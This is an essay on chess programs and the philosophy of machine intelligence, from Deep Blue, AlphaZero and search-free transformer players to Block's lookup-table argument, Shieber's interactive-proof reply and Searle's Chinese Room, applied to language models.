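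He added that people have little idea how they do these things. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 previously studied positions. The right one simply comes to mind, and we call this insight. If a computer did the same, we could watch it go through all 10,000, and the process would look laborious and stupid.

This argument refutes the claim that a process made of blind steps can't be intelligent. It doesn't show that Deep Blue was intelligent, since a pocket calculator is also made of blind steps. McDermott distinguishes the two by breadth. He called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent because its knowledge was extensive but confined to one tiny area.

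McDermott ended with a comparison to flight. Nobody denies that an airplane flies just because its wings stay still, and he thought it equally mistaken to deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess. Hofstadter had used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. They disagree about whether "think" describes a result or a particular way of getting one. "Fly" describes a result, so anything that stays up and travels through the air is flying. If "think" works the same way, McDermott is right. Hofstadter uses "deep thinking" for a particular way of getting a result, so a machine can get the result without it. Evidence about chess can't settle which usage is better, but to defend his, Hofstadter would still have to say what that particular way is.

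Van Gelder rejected the idea that chess computers search blindly. The number of possible lines grows so quickly that no conceivable machine could play well by examining them all, so a good program has to use knowledge of chess to decide which lines to skip. In his view, the knowledge that grandmasters and programmers had put into Deep Blue made its search intelligent, but only within the formal domain of chess.

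### Does a grandmaster search too?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further than McDermott and denied that Kasparov and Deep Blue chose their moves in fundamentally different ways. In MIT Technology Review (2007), he called Kasparov's brain "a massively parallel search engine", meaning that it searched through possible moves, with excellent rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising lines. Dennett granted that their search trees had very different shapes, since Kasparov could recognise and skip huge regions that Deep Blue had to go through. But neither could examine everything, so both took calculated risks about what to skip. Deep Blue's designers had done much of the work of deciding what to skip in advance, as had players, coaches and books for Kasparov. Dennett wrote that talk of "intuition" means only that Kasparov didn't know how his good moves came to him.

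The evidence on human players supports part of this. De Groot's master looked ahead along sixteen lines, some more than four moves deep. Simon and Munakata also describe Deep Blue's knowledge as corresponding to the kinds human players have. Dennett's remark about ignorance is fair too, because a player's account of his own thinking can't rule out work he was unaware of.

The gap between human and machine search fits Dennett's view less well. Simon and Munakata write that a human player almost certainly never searches more than 1,000 branches for a move. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes it had on average for a move. If a person finds moves of similar quality with less than a ten-millionth of the search, then most of the person's skill comes from something other than search.

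In the early 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. This suggests that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces rather than having better memories in general. Simon believed that strong players use this recognition to pick out the few moves worth considering.

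Dennett could answer that recognition may be a huge unconscious search, and that nobody has described a way to choose a move without computation. That is a good argument that Kasparov's brain computes, but a weaker argument that it searches over moves, because recognising a pattern is also computation and doesn't involve generating and testing moves. Recognising a known pattern and recalling how to respond is closer to retrieval than to search. If Simon was right, Kasparov relied on something like retrieval more than Deep Blue did, except in the opening and the endgame.

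### The AI effect

The change of mind that Shannon anticipated is common enough to have a name, the AI effect. When a machine masters a task that people associated with intelligence, they stop counting it as a sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with defining AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". In the 1996 report, the forecaster Paul Saffo predicted that people would look for a new arbitrary measure, and suggested the board game Go or filling in a tax form.

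Korf described a version of the effect among researchers. Successful branches of AI, such as computer vision and speech recognition, set up their own conferences and journals, and their members stopped calling themselves AI researchers. That left AI with its failures and untested ideas. IBM, for example, gave some credit for Deep Blue to "expert systems", a branch of AI that had gained commercial respect. Its evidence was the opening book, which Korf pointed out is just a table of moves to look up.

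The AI effect doesn't prove that people who dismiss a machine are only protecting human pride, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Until the 1990s, everyone who played chess brilliantly was a person with all a person's other abilities, so it was reasonable to treat great chess as a sign of a powerful mind. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play great chess without those other abilities, so someone who then stopped trusting chess as a test had learned something about chess. The change is suspicious if that person would have rejected any test the machine passed. One way to check is to ask critics beforehand which achievement would change their minds. Hofstadter named something, saying that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level.

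### From chess computers to language models

Defenders of language models sometimes use this history in an argument that has several weaknesses. They say that critics were wrong to claim Deep Blue only searched, so critics who now claim language models only retrieve are probably wrong too.

The critics of 1997 were right that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence. Nearly everyone on both sides agreed on this, and McDermott faulted only the reason the critics gave. Their bad argument about Deep Blue also isn't evidence that a different machine is intelligent. The history supports only the narrower point that a machine's working by a simple, repeated operation is not enough to show that it isn't intelligent, whether the operation is scoring positions or predicting the next token.

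Everyone agreed that Deep Blue examined millions of positions a second, and the argument was over whether that mattered. The claim that language models only retrieve is different because it is partly a factual claim about what their parameters hold and how they produce answers. Deep Blue's history isn't evidence either way, but researchers can test the claim by disguising planning problems or tracing an answer through a network's layers, and for the best models the results have gone against it.

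McDermott called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was narrow, a criticism that also applies far less to language models. Van Gelder recalled that René Descartes proposed telling people from machines by testing whether they could hold a conversation and do many different things. Deep Blue failed both tests. In 1997, Van Gelder thought machines with common sense might be centuries away, and invited readers to try the hopeless conversation programs then on the internet. Language models now converse fluently and can discuss a chess game, write a program and explain a tax form, though a model on its own still can't pick up a chess piece.

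But breadth alone doesn't show that a language model is intelligent. A national library covers more subjects than any person does, and nobody calls it intelligent. McDermott asked for creative responses to a wide variety of situations, so it still matters whether the model works out its answers or looks them up. A critic can accept that language models are broad and still think of them as libraries.

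It is also odd that critics fault language models for the opposite reason to chess computers. In 1997 people admired Kasparov for recognising patterns he had learned over a lifetime, and belittled Deep Blue for searching through possible moves. Critics of language models belittle them for relying on stored patterns, and Kambhampati, for one, thinks they lack systematic search. These critics are mostly not the people who dismissed Deep Blue, and Kambhampati's own position is consistent. But anyone who holds both opinions denies that either of the two main ways of choosing a chess move is intelligent, and would have trouble explaining how Kasparov played.

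Today's sceptics worry that a language model may have seen the questions on a written test during training. Deep Blue's critics didn't have this worry, because Kasparov could leave the opening book whenever he liked, and within a few moves the machine would have to play a position that nobody had ever seen.

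## Can stored knowledge replace search in chess?

Stored knowledge can replace most of the search in chess. A program could look up its moves in a precomputed table, or it could start with only the rules and try out moves until its time runs out. Chess programs fall between these extremes. Deep Blue relied mainly on search and had comparatively little stored knowledge. Since then the strongest programs have come to rely more on stored knowledge, and some networks play at about master level without any search program.

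### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase records, for every position with only a few pieces left, whether the side to move wins, draws or loses with perfect play. Programmers build it backwards, starting with all the checkmates. They then mark every position from which a player can reach one, then every position where each possible move leads to a marked position, and so on until there are no more positions to mark. A program with the finished table can play these endgames perfectly without looking beyond its next move.

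The two most comprehensive tablebases cover every ending with up to seven pieces, according to Rocky64's *Eight-piece tablebases*. In February 2026 the chess site Lichess announced a partial table for eight pieces. It covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on at least one file, which Lichess found make up about half of the eight-piece endings in practical games. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) links to a position in the table that takes 584 moves to win, if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

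Stored results can go beyond what a search finds. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes an ending in which Black has only one winning move. A strong engine with six-piece tables found the move after a minute on a laptop, but rated Black only slightly better. The eight-piece table shows a forced win.

Such cases rarely decide games. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a user posted the results of 50,000 very fast games between the chess program Stockfish with six-piece tables and the same program without them. The version with tables won 13,853 games and lost 13,671. On the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points higher is expected to score about 64%, the tables added about one point, which is less than the margin of error. In these endings, Stockfish did almost as well by searching as by looking up perfect stored results.

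Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody can build a table for the whole game. To replace search earlier in the game, a program needs stored knowledge that also applies to positions nobody has worked out.

### How AlphaZero's network guides its search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result. Silver et al. (2018) describe how the program uses these numbers in a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many simulated games. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program updates the average value of every move on the way there. At each step, the simulation follows the move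 with the highest total of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N* is the number that have passed through the position, and *c* is a constant that we can set to 1.

Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 81 visits and an average value of 0.55, so its total is 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/82 = 0.62. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 19 visits and an average value of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.65. The next simulation tries B, because A has already had so many visits. A move with a probability of 0.001 would rarely be tried. When the search finishes, the program plays the move with the most visits.

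The results of the search then train the network. Training shifts its probabilities towards the share of visits each move received, and its estimates towards the final results of the games. The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn provides better training data. The older system Soar worked on the same principle, storing what it found by searching as new rules.

DeepMind (2018) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's roughly 60 million. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that a human grandmaster was still more efficient, at about 100 positions per decision, according to VentureBeat. But AlphaZero did a great deal of searching before the match. It trained for nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games, according to the same report.

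### How Stockfish came to use a neural network

Stockfish is a chess program that searches with alpha-beta pruning, as Deep Blue did. Until August 2020, its evaluation function consisted of chess concepts that experts had written by hand. Its developers then added a small neural network as an alternative, an idea from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions from searches of moderate depth. The network therefore immediately estimates what such a search would find, and Stockfish uses these estimates in its own search.

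The network is slower than the old rules, even though a move changes only a few pieces and the program can reuse most of the previous calculation. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* reports a drop from 100 million to 50 million positions a second. The network's better knowledge far more than made up for the lost speed. Stockfish's developers wrote that version 12, the first with the network, would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost.

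Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. Leela examines about 40,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish. In April 2026 Leela was rated 3444 and Stockfish 3652, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Since 2024, Leela has moved from networks designed for images to transformers, like those in language models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found that this change added over 100 points to Leela's rating at the same search settings. With the new networks, Leela has won several online tournaments against fields that included Stockfish, though Stockfish is still generally considered the strongest program.

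### Playing without a search program

DeepMind researchers went further and removed the search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

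On Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, or fast chess, against human players. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had been in its training data. In a tournament between programs, the researchers compared it with networks that played both with and without search:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
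| DeepMind's transformer | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move when they searched. The ratings in the table come from games between these programs, so they aren't comparable with the 2895 rating.

The program's knowledge came from searches that Stockfish had done in advance. At 0.05 seconds per move, the estimates took about 8,864 days of computing time, or 24 years on a single processor. But the network learned an approximation of what Stockfish's search computes, rather than simply storing its answers. Each estimate falls into one of 128 ranges, which takes 7 bits to record, so the full set takes about 107 billion bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the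 network could hold about 1 billion bits. It also played well in positions that weren't in the set, which any new game soon reaches.

Ruoss and colleagues write that the network doesn't close the gap to Stockfish, and that making it larger may not be enough. A chess master who went through its games found occasional tactical mistakes. The network's input is only the current position, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. When it is winning easily, it rates many moves as equally good and may switch between ways of winning without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all had a winning chance above 99%, so even the games on Lichess involved a little search.

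Ruoss and colleagues call the rating of 2895 grandmaster level, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master". They point out that website ratings run well above those from in-person games, and that nobody has tested such networks at slow time limits.

Newer networks do better with less computation. Monroe and colleagues set up a tournament almost exactly as Ruoss and colleagues had. Running only once per move, Leela's transformer scored 2374, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's, and used about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Its training data came from games in which an earlier network had searched 600 positions per move. Monroe and colleagues found that the strength of the search that produced the games mattered far more than the kind of network that guided it.

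Search and stored knowledge can substitute for each other in chess, but the amount of search needed depends on how good the knowledge already is. In *CHSM8* (2026), a chess network called ChessLFM gained about 310 points when it searched three moves deep, but took 30 times as long over each move. Two of the study's networks, which had learned from games, still beat the searching version of ChessLFM more often than not while running once per move.

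Training a network to copy a search may not be the best way to teach it to play without one. Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's transformer further by having it play itself without search. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Another copy, trained only on puzzles, improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points, so a store of tactical patterns is evidently not enough for playing whole games.

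### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that runs once per move might rely only on patterns in the current position, or its layers might work out what happens a few moves later. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on a version of Leela with 15 layers and no search program, using 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a smaller network did not. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the list of numbers it holds for any square after any layer.

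In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its internal numbers should contain information about the rook's move before White has played anything, perhaps in the numbers for h4. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a second board with one small change that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards, then ran it on the original again, replacing the numbers for a single square at a single layer with those from the changed board.

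At layer 10, replacing the numbers at the square of the player's second move, h4 in this example, reduced the probability of the right first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the unrelated squares, the reduction was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found one attention value, out of about 1.5 million, that carried information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the right move's probability by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%.

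They also checked whether the network's numbers say which move comes later. For this they trained a probe, a very small model that reads another network's internal numbers. For each square *y*, it computes a score

(*U* **h**ᵧ) · (*V* **h**ₓ) + *c*

where **h**ᵧ is Leela's list of numbers for that square, **h**ₓ is its list for the square where the first move lands, and *U*, *V* and *c* are all that the probe learns. The highest score is the probe's guess for where the player's second move will land, and a second probe of the same form guesses where that piece comes from. The probe was right 92% of the time. On a copy of Leela with random parameters it managed only 15%, so the information came from what Leela had learned and not from the probe.

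The probe shows that Leela's numbers contain the later move, and the replacement experiment shows that Leela uses them. But each puzzle had one best line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they suggest could be called search. They also chose difficult positions, so Leela may not look ahead in ordinary ones.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed this up and found that probes could also identify the player's third and fourth moves, though with much lower accuracy for the fourth. Cruz then picked 609 puzzles in which Leela was undecided between two about equally good lines. Changing the network's internal values at a square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, even when the square belonged to a later move. This is some evidence that Leela compares lines,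 but Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Looking ahead doesn't guarantee the right move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the numbers after each layer of the same network into a choice of move. In 8,648 puzzles, the choice from a middle layer was the winning move, but the final output was a different move, usually a safer one instead of a sacrifice. The network still showed signs of looking ahead in these puzzles. When the researchers reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. Leela's full program also found the winning moves once it had searched enough.

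Without search, a chess network can miss a checkmate in one move. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a position where a newer Leela network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and the mating queen move 28.8%. They trace the mistake to the network overrating a defensive task. A simple program that tried every legal move once would have found the mate.

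Leela's network was trained only to predict which moves a search would favour. Nobody programmed it to look ahead, but working out the next few moves evidently helps it make those predictions.

### Language models that search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) added search to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained only on text records of board games. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and it can also work out the position after a move. On randomly generated boards, where general language models often make illegal moves, its chosen move was legal 99.6% of the time.

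In the first method, an ordinary program ran a tree search like AlphaZero's and called the model to supply moves, positions and estimates. The model's rating was about 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. Schultz and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but they estimated the ratings by comparison with Stockfish at blitz speeds, and their system would be too slow to play blitz. The gain of almost 300 points from search is more reliable than the ratings.

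In the second method, the model searched by writing, without an outside program. The researchers wrote out search trees as text, with moves, replies and evaluations from Stockfish, and trained the model to produce such text itself. In one position it first rated the wrong move highest, but after writing out the replies to its top three moves, it switched to the only winning one. It played better the more text it wrote. Here the stored knowledge includes how to search, so stored knowledge and search can no longer be cleanly separated.

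General chatbots had not reached this level by reasoning in words as of April 2026, when *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that its authors knew of no language model that had done so at competition standard. Developers have released stronger models since. Sandmann and colleagues see a resemblance between AlphaZero's training and that of reasoning models. A reasoning model tries many chains of thought, and training on the successful ones stores them in its parameters. This works where a program can check the answer. Schultz and colleagues write that it is still an open question how to score the steps of an ordinary conversation, which has no equivalent of Stockfish.

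## Would a machine that only looked up its answers be intelligent?

A chess tablebase plays some endings perfectly just by looking up its moves, but hardly anyone would say that it understands chess. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar table for conversation. He argued that a machine using it could talk like a person for an hour and still have no intelligence. If he was right, we can't tell whether something is intelligent from its answers without also knowing how it produced them.

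Block was arguing against a popular reading of the Turing test, that being intelligent just means passing it. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block thought judges were too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words and giving stock replies, such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

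Block therefore dropped the judge and considered a stricter definition, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". If a machine without intelligence could have even that capacity, no test of behaviour would be enough to establish intelligence.

### Aunt Bertha's table

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team that writes down every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps using the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a first remark, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth. A neater version stores a branching tree,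 with one reply for each thing the judge could say at each point.

Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compared it to a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because a person is at the other end. The only difference is that the programmers finished their work before the conversation started.

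Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had noticed the problem earlier, in a 1956 passage quoted in Shieber (2007), *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. They wrote that a machine with a suitable dictionary of replies would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without fitting the usual idea of it.

Block argues that if engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems by general methods, the intelligence belongs to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child however much the parents contributed. He therefore rejects the objection that the intelligence of any program belongs to its programmers.

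Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. He replies with a story about Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. He is certain to score one point out of two, and his play looks brilliant. Once we learn his method, we stop treating the games as evidence of his intelligence, without changing what "intelligent" means.

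Block doesn't require a thinker to work as people do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their minds worked differently. He rules out only one way of producing answers, and admits he can't say much about what intelligence requires beyond a certain "richness" of processing. This is a gap in his account, though he can fairly reply that we can reject a definition of life that makes paper clips alive without having a better one.

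### Counting the conversations

Nobody could build this table. If a conversation has 300 words and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000³⁰⁰ = 10¹²⁰⁰ possible strings of words. Nearly all are nonsense, but leaving out the nonsense still leaves far too many to store. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per letter, or roughly five bits per word, so each word is effectively a choice among about 2⁵ = 32 likely continuations. That gives 2¹⁵⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴⁵¹, plausible conversations of 300 words. The tree version needs to cover only the judge's half of the conversation, because the machine's replies are fixed. If the judge types 150 words, the tree still needs 2⁷⁵⁰, or nearly 10²²⁶, entries.

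| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Strings of 300 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10¹²⁰⁰ |
| Plausible English conversations of 300 words | 10⁴⁵¹ |
| Entries needed to answer 150 words from the judge | 10²²⁶ |
| Bits that the observable universe could store | 10¹²⁰ |
| Atoms in the observable universe | 10⁸⁰ |

At one entry per atom, the table would need the atoms of about 10¹⁴⁶ observable universes. Block puts the number of hour-long conversations at 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

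Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. This reply seems right, though limited in scope. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that, according to current physics, the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, however finely matter divides.

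### What a machine that could exist would have to do

Daniel Dennett raised the problem of size with Block at a conference in 1978. He proposed redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which the work multiplies with every added step. Block replied that this conceded his point, since the new definition depends on what happens inside the machine as well as on its behaviour.

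Block also found the new condition hard to state. If a thinker has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not meet the condition, because our brains may only delay that growth for long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, some version of the table might meet the condition, though this is very unlikely given the numbers above.

A machine has to be compact to answer in seconds, because signals can't travel faster than light. Even at 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre, the tightest packing that Shieber considers, a table with 10²²⁶ entries would be more than 10²⁴ light years across. Fetching a reply from it would usually take far longer than the age of the universe.

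Shieber grants that Block is "right in principle" but argues that a conversation can still expose a lookup table. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another that it has some ability by answering randomly chosen questions. A party without the ability may answer correctly by luck, but the chance of that shrinks with each question. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. The chance that it does so in more than three-quarters of 100 randomly chosen ones is below 1 in 500, and for 1,000 conversations it is below 1 in 10²⁷. Passing is therefore strong evidence that a machine can reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, including ones nobody has tried, and a machine that only looked up memorised replies would need entries for those too.

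Shieber then calculates how long the conversation must be to rule out a lookup table. His first, deliberately generous estimate is that the universe can hold 10²⁰⁰ bits, or about 2⁶⁷⁰. At five bits per word, no table could then cover every input of about 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. With the more recent estimate of 10¹²⁰ bits, 80 words are enough. Even if the first estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, about 800 words, or four minutes, would be enough.

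The argument works only if the judge chooses the questions freely. Shieber compares the alternative to a rigged demonstration, in which someone keeps to topics the machine's makers have prepared. Testing a language model on questions from its training text has the same fault. Shieber claims only that passing rules out Block's machine for all practical purposes, not that it proves intelligence.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, imagines someone who can't add, alone in a room with a book of instructions. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and want the sums. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels. The person finds the entry that matches the list and copies out the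 answer. Levesque agrees that this person would be producing sums without adding. But the book couldn't be built, because it would have 10²⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹²⁰ for every atom in the universe.

Book B is a pamphlet with a 100-entry table of single-digit sums and instructions for working down a column, writing the last digit of the total and carrying the rest to the next column. Someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, and with small changes its instructions work for lists of any length.

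Levesque also considers a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, which he thinks is about the limit of what anyone could build. He argues that someone who uses it repeatedly to add up the list of twenty numbers is still adding, just in a system with ten billion digits instead of ten, while someone who only looks up the sum of a single pair isn't. A large stored table can therefore be part of a real method if a general procedure combines its entries. The device is a useful comparison for language models, which seem to mix stored pieces with procedures.

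In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues instead that because the table is finite, a computer could in principle follow it, so nobody can prove from the theory of computation alone that computers can't converse like people. The physicist Roger Penrose had tried to prove a similar claim about computers from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems. Aaronson says that anyone who wants to show that computers can't converse like people must argue that doing so would take more resources than any computer could have.

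Aaronson argues that the important difference is between polynomial and exponential growth. If a program's memory grows polynomially, say with the square of the conversation's length, a conversation ten times as long needs 100 times the memory. The lookup table grows exponentially, so the same change takes it from 10²²⁶ entries to about 10²²⁵⁸.

Many critics of examples like Block's say that the table would not be a mind but that a compact program giving the same replies would be. Aaronson is "reluctant to take a position" on this, since it would make consciousness depend on a technical distinction about growth rates. The claim is easier to accept if compactness is treated as evidence of a mind rather than as what makes something a mind. The table's entries are enough to explain how it handles every conversation, but to explain how a small program does so, we have to suppose that it represents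 concepts and reasons with them.

### Could the table itself be intelligent?

Drew McDermott is the only one of these writers who rejects Block's point of principle. In 1997 he called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, first estimates the table's size. With a dictionary of 10,000 common words and some room for invented names, the judge could type about 10³⁶⁷ different things in a single turn, and a table for an hour-long conversation needs about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ branches. The table also has to store pauses, because a real Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

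McDermott then asks how the table could come to exist. If actors wrote the replies, the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay, so he excludes that case. He instead supposes that someone has written an intelligent program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers often speed up software by "unrolling" loops, which means replacing an instruction like "do this three times" with three copies of the steps to be repeated. Because the test lasts only an hour, they could go on unrolling the Aunt Bertha program until only the table remained, as a list of rules of the form "if the judge has typed this and then this, reply with that". No step changes the program's replies, and McDermott finds no step at which it stops being intelligent.

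Arguments of this form are weak because small changes can add up. A man can go bald even though losing any one hair doesn't make him bald. How the table gets filled is also a problem. The unrolling process has to work out what Aunt Bertha would say in every possible conversation, and the obvious way is to run the model's calculations for each one. If those calculations are thinking, the thinking happened while the table was being made, and the table is a recording of it. McDermott excluded the actors' table for that reason.

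He is more convincing when he warns against imagining ourselves in the machine's place. We picture a clerk running a finger down a list, notice that the clerk doesn't understand anything, and conclude that nothing in the system does. He had made much the same point about Deep Blue's "blind" steps.

### Language models and the table

By Shieber's method, language models are too small to hold a complete table of replies to inputs of ordinary length. A model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. That is less than 2³⁵, so even if each reply were a single bit, a complete table would cover inputs of just under seven words. A model a thousand times larger would reach nearly nine words, and most questions people ask are longer than that.

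A defender of the lookup view could fall back on a hybrid machine, which Block himself suggests. He writes that "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks" might be enough to match an ordinary, easily distracted person. Critics describe language models in a similar way, as storing replies to common questions and adapting them to new ones.

McDermott has a good answer. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." Block's table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might give. A program that stores the name and inserts it when needed can use one set for all of them. Each such trick replaces many entries with a rule. A bag of tricks big enough to handle unrestricted conversation would contain solutions to most of the hard problems in artificial intelligence, so there would be no reason to keep calling them tricks.

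So when a model succeeds on inputs it has never seen, it must be using rules of some sort, compressed enough to fit in its parameters. The best reasoning models still solve planning puzzles when random strings replace all the names, and no lookup table of feasible size could do this. But the conclusion applies only to tasks where a model succeeds on new inputs. A chatbot reciting the lyrics of a famous song behaves much like Block's machine.

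Compression into general rules distinguishes the model from Block's table, but it doesn't show that the model understands. ELIZA was also a compact program with general rules, and it could reply to anything, though usually poorly. A pocket calculator follows rules to add numbers that nobody has added before. To distinguish a mind from a calculator, we would need to know whether the system's rules have the richness that Block couldn't define, and we can't learn that from the size of the program.

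### The Chinese Room

The best-known objection to machine understanding comes from John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back. He gets so good at this that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of Chinese speakers" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*), but he still doesn't know a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer does just what he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. His objection applies whether or not the program looks up its answers.

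The rules in the room can be as compact and general as we like, so the arguments about size don't answer this objection. Many computer scientists reply that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of man and rulebook understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the book and leave the room, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

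Levesque wrote about Book B partly to attack this answer. Someone who memorises Book B really does learn to add, so someone who memorised a rulebook small enough to exist might really learn Chinese. The analogy has a weakness, because Levesque admits his student may never have heard of addition and may not know that the symbols stand for numbers. Knowing what the symbols stand for hardly matters for adding, which is mostly following a procedure, but it seems a much larger part of knowing a language.

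Searle's argument has a weakness too, because it relies on what the man notices. McDermott's warning applies to it, since the man could fail to understand Chinese while carrying out a process that does understand it. Block, whose example people often pair with Searle's, also disagrees with him and thinks some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent, provided their internal states affect one another as ours do.

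Aaronson points out that Searle can accept every practical claim about what programs will do. Searle has said that if his best friend turned out to have a microchip for a brain, he would conclude that the friend had never been a person. No conversation, puzzle or proof that a language model produces could answer this objection, which applies equally to every other computer program.

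## Does searching well enough count as intelligence?

Several computer scientists have set aside Searle's question about understanding and defined intelligence by what a system can achieve, or by how little it needs to achieve it. Under one of these definitions, the most intelligent agent possible is a searcher with unlimited time, while under another, a system gets no credit for skill that its makers obtained through search.

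### Knowledge that saves search

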